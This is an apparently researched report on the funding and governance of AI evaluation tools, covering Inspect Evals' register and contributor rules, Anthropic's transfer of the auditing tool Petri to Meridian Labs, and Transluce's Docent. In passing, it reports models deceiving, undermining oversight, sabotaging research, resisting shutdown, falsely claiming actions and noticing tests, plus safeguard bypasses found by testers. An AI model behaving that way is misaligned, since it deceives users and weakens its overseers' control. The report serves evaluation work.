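Other complaints arose because testers were using academic tests for work the tests weren't designed for. Testers wanted to change how a test scored answers or gave a model its tools, but they often had to edit the source code to do it. They also wanted to run hundreds of copies at once, and had trouble coordinating the runs and handling errors. The people who wrote the tests had little reason to add these features, and Arcadia said its own staff had no time, so government testers kept running into problems that Arcadia considered unnecessary.

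According to an AISI staff member, CAISI based its version of Cybench on a public fork in Inspect Evals. That spared CAISI from starting from scratch, but an error in shared code can affect both governments' results. Abbas and colleagues warned in July 2025 that mistakes in a central collection could spread through the field and that the collection could become a single point of failure.

Paying to maintain Inspect Evals also helps the Inspect framework. An engineer on AISI's core technology team said that bug reports and feature requests from Inspect Evals users had been very useful in guiding Inspect's development. Cutting the smaller contract could therefore deprive AISI's engineers of that feedback.

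### Three regrantors and $50,000

The money came through Manifund, the donation website that had also handled Duong's grants. Its regranting programme gives AI safety specialists budgets of at least $100,000 each and lets them choose projects without a committee. According to Manifund, projects can receive money within a week of a recommendation.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records three grants to Inspect Evals in October 2025. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave $20,000. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, also gave $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Together they gave the full amount Arcadia had requested, but the three months the money was meant to cover had already begun.

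Hobbhahn and Nanda both thought that a larger funder should take over in the long run. Hobbhahn described his $10,000 as a sign of support and said that such a funder should provide "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Nanda, who noted that evaluations were not his field, gave the last $20,000.

The application gives a rough idea of how much that funder would need. The full team, at £90,000 a quarter, would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000 at the exchange rate Arcadia seems to have used. If AISI kept paying its share, a donor would need to give $50,000 a quarter, or $200,000 a year. Hobbhahn's lower figure was therefore about right for maintaining the collection at the level Arcadia wanted, while millions would pay for something considerably larger.

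Manifund's programme was a poor fit for a recurring cost like this. Manifund describes good regrants as small, fast and often early-stage, and thinks slower funders with more money are better suited to supporting an organisation's yearly plans. Still, in July and August 2025 its regrantors gave about $18,000 in bridge funding to another open tool, TransformerLens, a library for studying what happens inside language models. Both TransformerLens and Inspect Evals had existing users and needed money for a short period, and regrantors could decide quickly.

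Arcadia had received much larger grants for other work. Open Philanthropy recommended £1,256,600, more than 20 times the AISI contract for the autumn, for an office space, effective altruism groups in London and programmes to build an AI safety community. An organisation can look well funded while one of its projects is short of money to pay its engineers.

The regrantors' jobs gave them some interest in the result. People use the collection to test Google DeepMind's models, among others, and Apollo uses the framework it is built on. But Nanda and Hobbhahn were spending donors' money through Manifund, not their employers', and neither attached conditions in his public comments. Anyone worried about influence would have more reason to look at AISI, which had paid for the project since January and could decide whether to renew the contract.

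When Apollo Research gave up its own framework, it had expected to wait longer for new features because outside maintainers might have other priorities. Hobbhahn's grant helped pay for maintainers of a related project but did not entitle Apollo to faster service.

Arcadia wanted to use the three months to find partners and long-term funding. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, said Arcadia was still working under an AISI contract in spring 2026. Jay also said that a restructuring was under way and its outcome was uncertain. Manifund's list of grants up to June 2026 contains no second grant to Inspect Evals.

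### A register for new tests

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now keep that code in separate repositories and ask for a listing in the Inspect Evals Register, an index on the project's website. Existing tests stayed in the main package and worked as before.

The maintainers gave two reasons, neither of them financial. First, they could not easily keep more than 120 tests stable in one package. Two tests may need different versions of the same library to give reproducible results, and one installation can't normally contain both. Putting each test in its own sealed environment would avoid the conflict, but the maintainers thought this would make the tests harder to write and use.

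For example, a test called SciKnowEval depends on gensim, a text-analysis library that the maintainers install only on Python 3.12 and older. By November 2026, the rest of the collection could run on Python 3.13 and 3.14, but SciKnowEval could not. The package has over a hundred tests, and somebody has to look into problems like this whenever Python or a popular library changes.

The second reason was the conflict between quality and easy access. Users wanted reliable tests, but checking them thoroughly meant a long review for every contributor. The maintainers decided that this would not scale and was a poor way to help users find the tests they needed. They pointed to Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, which also started with one shared repository. When that repository grew too large, its developers moved to a central index of packages hosted by others.

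The new arrangement divides the work differently:

| Job | Test in the main package | Test in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the code | The project's shared repository | The author's own repository |
| Checking a new test | Maintainers reviewed the code and compared its results with published ones | Automated checks and an AI review; quality standards are advisory |
| Managing dependencies | Maintainers keep the tests compatible with one another | The author looks after that test alone |
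| Fixing bugs | Maintainers and approved contributors | The author |
| Delivering an update | A new release of the package | A new version in the author's repository, then a change to the listing |
| Installing the test | One package for the whole collection | A separate download for each test |

To list a test, an author must declare Inspect as a dependency, define the test in Inspect's format and make it installable. The author also fills in a short file that points to an exact version of the code. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, the version exists and the name is not already in use.

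According to the Inspect Evals guide to the register, Anthropic's Claude model then checks whether the test looks runnable and matches its description. It also looks for security problems, such as code that steals passwords or runs a model's commands outside a proper sandbox. Claude repeats this review when an author changes something important, such as the version of the code. A maintainer can overrule Claude, and authors can appeal if they think it blocked them by mistake.

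Maintainers probably save the most time on reviewing new tests, because authors now decide how thoroughly to compare their results with published ones and how often to repeat manual tests. Maintainers also no longer have to fit each new test's dependencies into the shared package. They have not published an estimate of the hours saved, and they still have more than 120 older tests to maintain.

Authors do much of that work. They have to choose stable versions of datasets and libraries, explain how the scoring works and show how they validated the test. The listing points users to a specific version of the test, which protects them from unexpected changes. After fixing a bug, authors have to update the listing, or users who follow its instructions will keep getting the version with the bug.

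In its 2025 funding application, Arcadia argued that without Inspect Evals people would have to rely on unmaintained research code in separate repositories. Under the register, new tests are once again in separate repositories. They use a common framework, and the listing gives users exact instructions, but nobody guarantees that a test's author will still be fixing bugs in two years, and Chu and colleagues' account of academic incentives suggests that many will not.

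Generality Labs offers a template with automated checks, a list of good practices and instructions for AI coding agents. It should help authors write decent code at the start, but it doesn't ensure that they will answer bug reports after moving on to another project.

The register addresses one of the testers' complaints, because an update to one registered test can't break another, but it does less about trust. The standards are advisory, and if authors don't follow them, government testers may have to do their own checks, as they did in 2025. The maintainers plan to show which standards each test meets, which would at least help users decide which tests to check more closely.

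The register also reduces the maintainers' control over which tests people can find. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known evaluation organisations. Tests by individuals without outside publication or adoption generally did not get in. Tests on the register don't have to meet these preferences, so a little-known researcher can list a test critical of a large developer without persuading a government contractor that it is important. Users get a wider choice, but they have to judge quality for themselves.

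### Pre-approved contributors and a new maintainer

In late May 2026, anyone could still submit a fix for an existing test. The maintainers told contributors to expect a review within a couple of days, after an AI system did the first checks. They encouraged contributors to use AI coding agents but required a human to review and test the code before submission. Contributors also had to write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers did not want to spend time talking to an unlabelled AI.

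By 25 September the rule was much stricter. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the project would accept pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who found a fault could report it and upload the records of the test run, which maintainers would use to diagnose the fault and judge how serious it was.

The notice gave no reason for the change. One plausible explanation is the rise in machine-written contributions, which has put pressure on maintainers across open-source software. The team's rules from May already addressed AI-written messages. But the team may have had other reasons, including security or a wish to spend less time on reviews.

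The rule saves maintainers from reviewing code they did not ask for, but they have to write more fixes themselves or find an approved contributor to write them. A good bug report with full records may be more useful than a hasty fix, particularly if the fix would change scores. But someone who has already solved a problem can no longer send in the solution without approval. A newcomer who wanted to contribute as Duong did would now need that approval first.

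The change also makes the three-day limit for reviewing pull requests, part of the 2025 response standards, easier to meet, because fewer people can submit them. A better way to compare the project's speed before and after the change is to measure how long maintainers take to resolve reported faults, including those reported by people they don't know.

The September notice also listed the maintainer as Generality Labs, which describes itself as a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI and the measures against them. Arcadia was still in charge in spring 2026, and by late May new tests were already using a template from Generality Labs, so Generality Labs probably took over between then and September. The restructuring that Jay mentioned may have led to the change, but neither organisation has publicly confirmed a connection.

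Generality Labs does not name its funders on the project's page or say whether it took over Arcadia's contract with AISI. Arcadia disclosed in its application who was paying, how much and for how long. Outsiders have none of this information about the current maintainers, so they cannot judge how long the money will last or who might influence how it is spent.

Work on Inspect Evals has continued. In September the collection did not support Python 3.14, but by 23 November nearly all of its tests could run on it, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The version number rose from 0.22.0 to 0.30.0 in those two months. The package still lists AISI as its author, and the code is still in the British government's GitHub account. A government can replace a contractor more easily when it controls the main repository, because users don't have to move to a fork. The project has continued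 through one change of maintainer, but it may never have been without AISI's money.

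## Petri: a developer's tool given to a nonprofit

Anthropic developed Petri and used it to test its Claude models. On 7 May 2026, it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, JJ Allaire's nonprofit, because it wanted people outside the company to see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs now controls the code, but Anthropic's remaining influence depends partly on who pays for the work. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the introduction to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, names a funder.

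### From a fellowship project to version 3.0

Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows program, which temporarily supports researchers working on AI safety. Anthropic released it on 6 October 2025, after using it to test 14 leading models with 111 starting scenarios. The tests produced examples of deception, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine human oversight. Before the release, AISI, a government body, had used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

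Later that year Anthropic released a companion tool, Bloom. Petri tests for many kinds of problem behaviour, while Bloom examines one in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour in ordinary language, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Bloom then writes the scenarios and scoring criteria and runs the tests. Anthropic wanted a faster way to make new tests because old ones lose their value when they end up in developers' training data or when models become too capable for them. Bloom can produce different tests for the same behaviour depending on how it is set up, so Anthropic told users to cite the configuration file with any score.

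Anthropic added scenarios in version 2.0, in January 2026, and announced version 3.0 together with the transfer. Version 3.0 separates the code that runs the auditor from the code that runs the target, the model under test. According to Useful Machines, a commentary site that summarised Meridian Labs' account, the earlier design tied the two so closely that users found it hard to change either.

Version 3.0 also has an add-on, Meridian Labs' *Dish*, meant to make tests harder for models to recognize. Models often notice they are being tested, which affects most tests of this kind. The auditor normally invents the target's tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. With Dish, the target runs inside a real coding assistant and gets that product's actual instructions and tools. Dish supports Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex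 CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Useful Machines notes that the auditor still simulates the tools' output, so a model may notice other clues.

### Choices that an owner could tilt

Users can read Petri's code and replace almost every part of it. But comparisons between models are most useful when everyone runs the same test, which often means the built-in one. Whoever maintains that test therefore has some influence over which models look safe.

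Petri's starting scenarios, which are short instructions given to the auditor, determine what it looks for. Meridian Labs supplies more than 170, including one that tests whether the target encourages the delusions of a user having a manic episode. An owner that knew its own model's weaknesses could leave out the scenarios that test for them, and outsiders reading the list would have trouble noticing what was missing.

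The bias could also be unintentional. Researchers tend to write tests for failures they have already seen, and Anthropic's researchers see more of Claude than of other models. Their tests might make Claude look worse, because they target its known faults, or better, because Anthropic has had time to correct those faults.

The scoring rubric contains value judgments. The judge model scores the target from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions and cites particular messages to explain each score. The dimensions include whether the target did something "concerning" and whether it did something "admirable". Reasonable people will disagree about some cases, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic's original summary listed it among the misaligned behaviours that Petri had brought out, but some readers would admire a model that reported a serious fraud. A company whose model often reports wrongdoing would benefit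 from a rubric that counted such reports as admirable.

The choice of judge also matters. Users pick the models for all three roles, but Meridian Labs' example commands for Petri use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the target. Anyone who copies an example will therefore have an Anthropic model grade an OpenAI model. If Claude judges give higher scores to answers that sound like Claude's, the results will unintentionally favour Anthropic.

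One remedy is to use judges from several developers. Researchers working on Petri have tried this for the dimension that measures whether a model realises it is being tested. They compared several judges' scores with human ratings, then averaged the scores of the two that agreed best with people, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. This costs more because two models have to read every transcript.

Even the technical defaults can affect a comparison. By default, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns, the auditor can roll it back, and an optional filter that rejects unconvincing messages from the auditor is off. The auditor cannot write the opening words of the target's reply, because many leading models no longer allow this. In one experiment with a more thorough method of making the auditor realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5.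 Making that method the default could improve the tool, but it would change how Anthropic's models compare with OpenAI's.

Software fixes can have similar effects. Judge models sometimes refuse to score a transcript because its content is too harmful, and before version 3.0.6 a refusal could crash that part of the test. Petri now keeps the transcript and records no score. This is better than a crash, but the unscored transcripts may well include some of the worst ones, so averaging only the remaining scores could make the target look safer than it is.

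### What moved to Meridian Labs

Petri's code was originally in a GitHub account called safety-research. Meridian Labs moved it to its own account during the work on version 3.0, and an automated process there publishes the package that users install, so the nonprofit can decide which changes to accept and when to release them. It may also have given merge rights to people at Anthropic or AISI. That would be a sensible way to keep experienced reviewers, but it would make the separation less complete.

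Meridian Labs keeps version 2.0 on a separate branch, so researchers can still install it to repeat an older study. Most commands work the same in both versions, but people who had built their own software on Petri had to adapt it.

Bloom moved as well. The Python Package Index (PyPI, 2026) lists two releases of the new Bloom package on 23 April, two weeks before Anthropic announced Petri's transfer. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that Bloom now generates the scenarios and passes them to Petri's auditor and judge. A single team can keep the two tools compatible, but a mistake in Petri's judge can now also affect Bloom's results.

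Anthropic announced that it had handed over development to Meridian Labs, which implies that the nonprofit also plans new features. Meridian Labs shares that work with AISI's Red Team, a government group that looks for ways to make AI systems misbehave. The nonprofit's documentation describes both Petri and Dish as collaborations with the team.

Most of Anthropic's judgments probably moved with the code. The 111 original scenarios and the 70 in version 2.0 add up to 181, close to the number in Meridian Labs' collection, and the rubric has grown only from 36 dimensions to 38. Keeping the old material makes it easier to compare new results with old ones, but a rival who distrusted Anthropic's choices in April still had much the same reason to distrust them in June. An outside review of the scenarios and the rubric would do more to address that distrust than a change of owner.

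The people who wrote Petri may not have changed employer when the tool was transferred. Eight researchers signed the first Petri report, and seven of them also signed the one on Bloom. Anthropic didn't mention any of them moving in its announcement. Although the company gave up formal control, its researchers have continued to work with AISI and others since the transfer to make Petri's tests more realistic, as one would expect given how well they know the tool.

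The announcement also doesn't mention money or model credits, which are free or discounted use of a developer's models. Credits are valuable because Petri is expensive to run. A full test of one model can take up to 5,100 turns (170 scenarios of 30 turns), and the auditor and judge models add to the cost. Meridian Labs warns users to expect a few hours and a considerable bill. If Anthropic gave Meridian Labs free use of Claude for development, the subsidy would be useful, and it would also give Meridian Labs a reason to build and test Petri mostly with Claude.

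Anthropic is also a major user of Petri. It has run the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so its staff probably find many of the bugs and have strong views on which features should come next. Meridian Labs would have good reason to listen to them even if Anthropic paid nothing. METR and Apollo have similar influence over Inspect, but neither makes the models it tests.

It is harder to judge how well Meridian Labs serves other users. Its release notes, which run from version 3.0.0 to 3.0.9, list some changes that plainly help people test other companies' models. In version 3.0.5, for example, the developers simplified how Petri describes tools to a model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok had rejected the old format. They also added ways to select individual scenarios and to give the judge extra instructions.

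The notes have no dates or authors, so they don't show whether Anthropic's engineers still write much of the code, or whether replies to outsiders have become faster or slower. The repositories' records of code changes and bug reports are the place to check. A fair comparison would separate Anthropic's requests from everyone else's.

### Who runs Meridian Labs

The best available description of Meridian Labs' legal form is second-hand, from a copy of a Wikipedia article from March 2026. *Joseph J. Allaire* calls the organisation Meridian Research Labs and describes it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that Allaire co-founded in 2025. A 501(c)(3) is a US charity that pays no tax on most of its income and can't distribute profits to the people who run it. Anthropic also calls Meridian Labs a nonprofit, but a tax record would be much stronger evidence of its status than either source.

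Most such charities have to publish an annual return that lists their income, their directors and the pay of senior staff. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names, so even a complete return might not show whether Anthropic was a donor unless Meridian Labs chose to disclose it.

Allaire is also a visiting researcher at CAISI, according to the same article. Posit's staff page, *JJ Allaire*, lists him as founder and executive chairman of the company, which makes RStudio. These roles mean that he divides his time and has worked with government testers in two countries, but neither ties him to a developer whose models Petri tests.

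He is also central to the whole group of tools. PyPI's *JJ Allaire* lists 15 packages, 13 of them in the Inspect and Petri family, including Inspect, Inspect Evals, Bloom and Dish. A listing shows that his account has a role in managing the package, though other people may have the same rights. When Petri depended on Anthropic and Inspect on AISI, trouble at one organisation could leave the other tool's maintainers unaffected. Now a long illness or a dispute involving him could slow work on both.

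Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the introduction to Petri's documentation lists Meridian Labs' board, staff, funders or paying customers, or mentions a policy on conflicts of interest. A useful policy would state whether the nonprofit accepts money from companies whose models Petri tests, and whether those companies' employees can approve changes to the scoring.

Meridian Labs, Petri's new owner, is separate from the Meridian Institute, which was the first manager of the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme whose backers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Confusing the two could lead readers to think that Petri's new owner used to distribute Anthropic's money.

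The other is Meridian in Cambridge, England, a shared workspace that also runs events and fellowships. Longterm Wiki's *Meridian — Operating Costs* records that Open Philanthropy recommended £717,807 for it over three years. That grant was not for Meridian Labs, but the two organisations are particularly easy to confuse because researchers from the Cambridge one have worked on Petri with AISI and Anthropic.

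### Use by AISI and by competitors

AISI is the only outside user Anthropic names in its announcement. According to Anthropic, the institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. A model might do this by quietly weakening an experiment, or by hiding a flaw in a safety test it is helping with. Such behaviour is hard to catch with a fixed list of questions, because the test has to give the model a believable research job and several chances to cheat, so an auditor that can improvise suits the task. Dish includes scenarios on sabotage and on resisting shutdown.

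AISI's use of Petri is good evidence that the tool is useful for serious work, but little evidence about whether the transfer has made people trust it more. AISI first used Petri before the public release, when Anthropic still owned it. AISI also helps develop Petri, so it is not an independent judge of the tool.

*Open Source AI News*, a blog run by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, described the arrangement as a possible template in which a lab donates a tool, an independent body manages it and a regulator adopts it. The three roles overlap more than this suggests. AISI is not a regulator, it shares the development work with Meridian Labs, and Allaire used to work at AISI.

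Use by Anthropic's competitors would be more convincing. If OpenAI or Google published Petri scores for its own models, using the standard scenarios and a judge it had not trained, that would show that a company with good reason to object had accepted the tool. The current documentation makes such tests easier, and Dish supports both companies' coding assistants, but neither fact shows that the companies accept Petri.

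### How far the transfer helps

The best argument for the transfer is that a company should not be able to rewrite the test that its own models and its rivals' models take. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that Anthropic gave up direct control of a tool it uses to assess its own products. Before May 2026, Anthropic could have softened a scoring rule just before releasing a new Claude model. It could still do so in a private copy, but it would need Meridian Labs' agreement to change the public version. Outsiders could then compare Anthropic's published scores with the ones they get from the public version.

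The transfer also helps with maintenance. Fellowships end, and a company's researchers have other projects. Meridian Labs works on Inspect too, so the same people can update Petri when Inspect changes. They have already adapted Petri to Inspect's newer way of shortening long conversations and improved how Inspect's viewer displays Petri transcripts. Having Meridian Labs maintain Petri probably makes it more likely to survive a change of priorities at Anthropic.

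But Petri's future now depends on Meridian Labs' finances, and it is unknown how long the nonprofit's funding will last. Anthropic could have afforded to maintain Petri for years, though it had not promised to. A small nonprofit may care more about the tool and still run out of money. If Anthropic turned out to be paying most of the bills, it could end the work by not renewing a grant. The transfer would then have given Meridian the power to approve code changes but left Anthropic with much of the control over whether development continues. If AISI were paying, the British government could end the work in the same way.

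Independence also doesn't determine how people use the scores. Useful Machines argues that developers can still train their models to pass a test, or advertise a good result as if it were a certificate. Publishing Petri's scenarios makes the test easier to check, but also easier to train for. Mitchell notes that people must still decide which scenarios to include and what the results mean. Meridian Labs is now formally responsible for those decisions, and it would help if it published its reasons for each change to the rubric.

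Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers still control access to their models, whoever owns Petri. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which a thorough audit is likely to do. A provider might have good reason to block an auditor, since an audit can look much like an attempt to misuse a model. Government testers with special access are less likely to be blocked than students or small nonprofits, so the people with the fewest ties to developers may find it hardest to run a full audit.

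### The comparison with the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic compared Petri's transfer with its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many shared software projects. MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In both cases, Anthropic gave a nonprofit something it had created that other companies might hesitate to adopt while a competitor owned it.

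The organizations that received Petri and MCP work differently. MCP went to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Companies pay annual fees to join, and those that pay the most get seats on its governing board. The board decides on the budget and new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. So Anthropic's rivals share the costs and have a formal say, and outsiders can see which companies are members.

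In its announcement, Anthropic compares the purpose of donating Petri to that of donating MCP, but it mentions no members, fees or board seats at Meridian Labs. Petri may not have received the same protections as MCP, and nothing in the announcement guarantees that OpenAI or Google will have as much say over Petri as Anthropic does.

But copying the MCP arrangement would create its own problems. Companies pay to support MCP partly because a common standard helps them sell products. Petri can produce results that embarrass them, so they have less reason to pay for it and more reason to want influence over it. Selling board seats to AI developers would give them control of the budget for testing their own models. Singapore's Project Moonshot already has a similar arrangement.

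Meridian Labs could accept fees from several developers without letting them influence decisions about scenarios and scoring. No single company could then cut off all the money, and rivals could watch each other for signs of special treatment. But it would be hard to get developers to pay for a test they could not control and could use for free.

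## Docent: a nonprofit's tool with a paid service

Transluce, the nonprofit that makes Docent, pays for its work with donations and earned revenue. It publishes Docent's code and runs a hosted version that people can sign up for. It also helps large organisations install Docent in their own cloud accounts. In 2026 Transluce stopped giving general support to people who run Docent on their own servers, which is a problem for outside researchers whose transcripts are too sensitive to upload.

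### From transcripts to an answer

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* says that the transcript of a single AI agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. An agent's scores show how often it failed, but people have to read the transcripts to find out why.

Docent splits that reading between database queries and language models. It accepts any text transcript and can load Inspect's files directly, according to Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*. The user then types a question into an AI coding assistant, which writes a short program, an Analysis Plan, to answer it. Transluce gives an example with four steps:

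1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A language model reads each transcript separately and summarises any mistakes the agent made.
3. Another query collects the summaries.
4. A language model sorts them into five to ten categories.

This takes 101 calls to a model, 100 for the summaries and one for the sorting. Users can require their own approval before any model starts reading. They can also open the transcript behind a result to check whether the model read it correctly.

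Transluce used a similar plan to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. The first step in such a plan is to find the tasks on which the newer model did worse. A language model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task.

Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there isn't one. It recommends using such comparisons to suggest hypotheses, then having a model assess each transcript separately.

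Setting up Docent requires an account and either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to Transluce's *Installation*. Someone auditing Claude may therefore have Anthropic's assistant plan the analysis. The plan is ordinary Python code, so the auditor can read and edit it, and can choose another company's model to do the reading. Meridian Labs' free Inspect Scout does similar work.

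### Three ways to run Docent

| | Hosted version | Enterprise installation | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the transcripts | Transluce's servers | The customer's own cloud account | The user's own computers |
| Setting up | The user creates an account | Transluce works with the customer | The user does everything |
| Signing in | Docent account | Docent account or Microsoft work account | Account on the user's own server |
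| Help | Chat with Transluce's developers, or its Slack group | Transluce's enterprise team | No general support |
| Price | None published | By arrangement | No fee, but the user pays for servers and model calls |

Transluce seems to have no public price list. In May 2026, the index of its *Docent* documentation listed no page on prices or billing, and enterprise buyers have to email for terms. A university therefore can't tell in advance whether it could afford a private installation, and outsiders can't estimate how many customers Transluce would need to cover its costs.

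The extra enterprise features that Transluce documents are for security and administration, not analysis. In November 2026, it listed sign-in through Microsoft Entra (which many companies use to manage staff accounts), separate accounts for automated programs, and exportable audit records. Customers also get a Terraform module, code that sets up cloud servers automatically.

The access log shows how much work has gone into this. According to Transluce, Docent records who asked to open a collection of transcripts, when, from which internet address, and whether it let them in. If Docent can't save the record, it refuses the request. Whoever administers the database can still alter the log, so a customer can send copies to storage that the administrator can't change. A bank or a government department might insist on features like these before letting its staff use Docent, but a student analysing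 a public benchmark has little use for them.

### Public code with an uncertain licence

Anyone can read Docent's server code on GitHub, but it is less clear what else they may do with it. In August 2026, Transluce's GitHub page showed no licence for Docent, though it showed MIT or Apache licences for several other projects. GitHub displays a licence when it recognises a licence file, so Docent may have no licence, or one that GitHub didn't recognise.

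DepScope's *docent-python* lists the client under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence similar to MIT. Users install the client on their own computers to send requests to the server. The client's licence doesn't necessarily cover the server, the database code or the web interface, the parts a fork would need most.

This matters because publishing code doesn't by itself give others the right to copy, change and redistribute it. Transluce calls its tools open source in its appeal to donors, so it probably wants people to reuse them. But an organisation planning to spend months on a fork would want written permission, which Transluce could quickly give by adding a standard licence file.

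Few outsiders seem to work on the code. The GitHub page showed 119 stars (similar to bookmarks), 11 forks, one open bug report and seven open pull requests. Inspect had received pull requests from 155 accounts by September 2025. Docent could still have many users, because people who use the hosted version have little reason to touch the code. They report problems by chat or on Slack, so outsiders can't measure Transluce's response times the way they can measure Inspect's.

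The client has changed quickly. PyPI's *docent-python* shows version 0.1.63a0 in May 2026. By October, the client had a new package name and had reached version 0.1.88, according to PyPI's *docent*. Someone uploaded that version from a Mac, without the provenance record that would let users trace the package to its source code. Automated publishing, which Meridian Labs uses for Petri, can create such a record.

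### The $11 million target

In an undated appeal for donations on Manifund, Transluce said it wanted to raise $11 million "for this year" and hoped to get $2 million of that through Manifund. The appeal's comments were 11 months old in November 2026, so Transluce probably posted it in or shortly before December 2025, and "this year" could mean 2025 or 2026.

It planned to divide the money roughly as follows. The dollar amounts assume that Transluce reached the full target:

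- 60%, or $6.6 million, would expand its existing research, including more research engineers.
- 15%, or $1.65 million, would pay for testing new models and studying risks of public concern, such as manipulation and harm to children.
- 10%, or $1.1 million, would go to governance, including standards for evaluators and technical advice to governments.
- 10%, or $1.1 million, would start new research, for example on how several AI systems can fail together.
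- 5%, or $550,000, would cover overheads such as offices and lawyers.

The budget has no separate line for Docent. Maintaining the tool probably comes under the 60% for research, where it competes for money with hiring researchers and buying computing time. Donors therefore can't tell whether an extra $100,000 would fix bugs in Docent or pay for an unrelated experiment.

If total funding were $11 million, earned revenue's 20% share would be $2.2 million. If the $11 million were donations alone and made up the other 80%, total funding would be $13.75 million and earned revenue $2.75 million. Both revenue estimates may be too high, because the 20% was a share of the money Transluce had then, not of the larger amount it hoped to raise.

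Some of the earned revenue may have come from contracts such as the one with the EU AI Office rather than from Docent, and Transluce doesn't say how much each activity brings in. One large government contract could produce the same 20% as fifty small software customers, but all of that income could end when the contract expired.

Transluce doesn't say in the appeal how much it had already raised or who its main donors were. Its annual charity returns should list donations and income from services separately, so they would be the best place to check the 20% figure and see whether it has grown.

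Several people at AI companies have endorsed Transluce. In comments on the appeal, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Docent influential and encouraged others to donate, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic praised the research. Both companies use Docent, so their opinions are informed, but neither man said he had donated.

### Grants now, revenue later

Transluce tells donors that, in the short term, grants give it time to turn its earned revenue into a sustainable business. In the long term, it says, they would subsidise public service work that customers won't pay for. Throughout, they would help it hire senior staff and take on projects that take years to produce results.

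The short-term part is plausible. Enterprise customers who want security features won't sign until the software has them, so somebody has to pay the engineers in the meantime. Docent also has users who can afford to pay, including AI developers and Bridgewater Associates, a large investment firm. A grant that helps Transluce win customers like these could pay for maintenance for much longer than a grant spent directly on bug fixes. Arcadia Impact, by contrast, used its bridge grant for Inspect Evals to cover a three-month gap and still needed a long-term funder.

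But at 20%, revenue would have to grow fivefold to replace all the donations even if spending stayed the same, and Transluce was planning to spend more.

The long-term part is harder to test. Transluce acknowledges that commercial incentives can conflict with the public interest, and expects grants to keep it focused on the public interest when that happens. This works only if donors keep giving after the business succeeds. They may decide that an organisation with millions in sales no longer needs their money, particularly if smaller projects are short of funds. Transluce also says it uses philanthropic funding "so that we can design it openly and in the public interest." As donations become a smaller share of its income, it will need another reason to keep Docent open.

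Donors could make a grant conditional on a clear licence for the server code, or on paying for one engineer to help researchers who can't use the hosted version. After a year, they could check whether the grant had produced something that customers would not have bought. This would be much harder to check after a general donation to an $11 million budget.

Transluce thinks it might fail by making popular tools that don't fundamentally change how people understand AI. Revenue would not reveal that failure, because customers may pay for a tool that does little for public oversight.

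### Customers and subjects

Transluce lists the model developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines among Docent's users, but doesn't say which users pay. The pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4 also used Docent. Transluce runs its own tests of leading models and publishes the results, so it could be testing a customer's models.

The conflict of interest is milder for Docent than it would be for Petri, which has built-in scenarios and a scoring rubric. Docent's users bring their own transcripts, choose the model that reads them and ask their own questions. A paying developer would find it hard to bias Docent in its own favour without making the tool worse for everyone.

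The conflict is more serious for Transluce's own reports. Transluce might delay testing a customer's new model or describe a bad result more gently. Some evidence suggests it is willing to embarrass developers. It tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model persistently claimed to have taken actions for users that it had not taken, and the published findings got wide press coverage. However, Transluce does not name OpenAI as a Docent user, so the case shows less about how it would treat a customer.

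Transluce also says it found ways around safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every leading system it tested. The appeal doesn't name those systems. If they included Claude or Gemini, the finding would be better evidence that Transluce is willing to criticise companies that use Docent.

The EU AI Office differs from other customers because it supervises companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe. Its contract makes Transluce less dependent on those companies for income. But if Transluce advises the regulator about a company that also pays for Docent, either side might question its advice. A developer might also hesitate to keep internal transcripts on servers run by its regulator's contractor. An enterprise installation avoids this problem by keeping the transcripts in the developer's own cloud.

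Transluce helped write AEF-1, a standard that covers the independence of outside evaluators, but its appeal describes no policy on taking money from companies whose models it tests. Transluce could ease concern about its independence by naming the developers that pay it and publishing the share of its revenue that comes from its largest customer.

FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, takes a different view of commercial income, saying in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropic funding to ensure its independence. Donors can have interests of their own, so this doesn't settle whether philanthropic or commercial funding is safer. FAR.AI also publishes a policy that forbids retaliation against people who report violations, so outsiders can at least read its rules.

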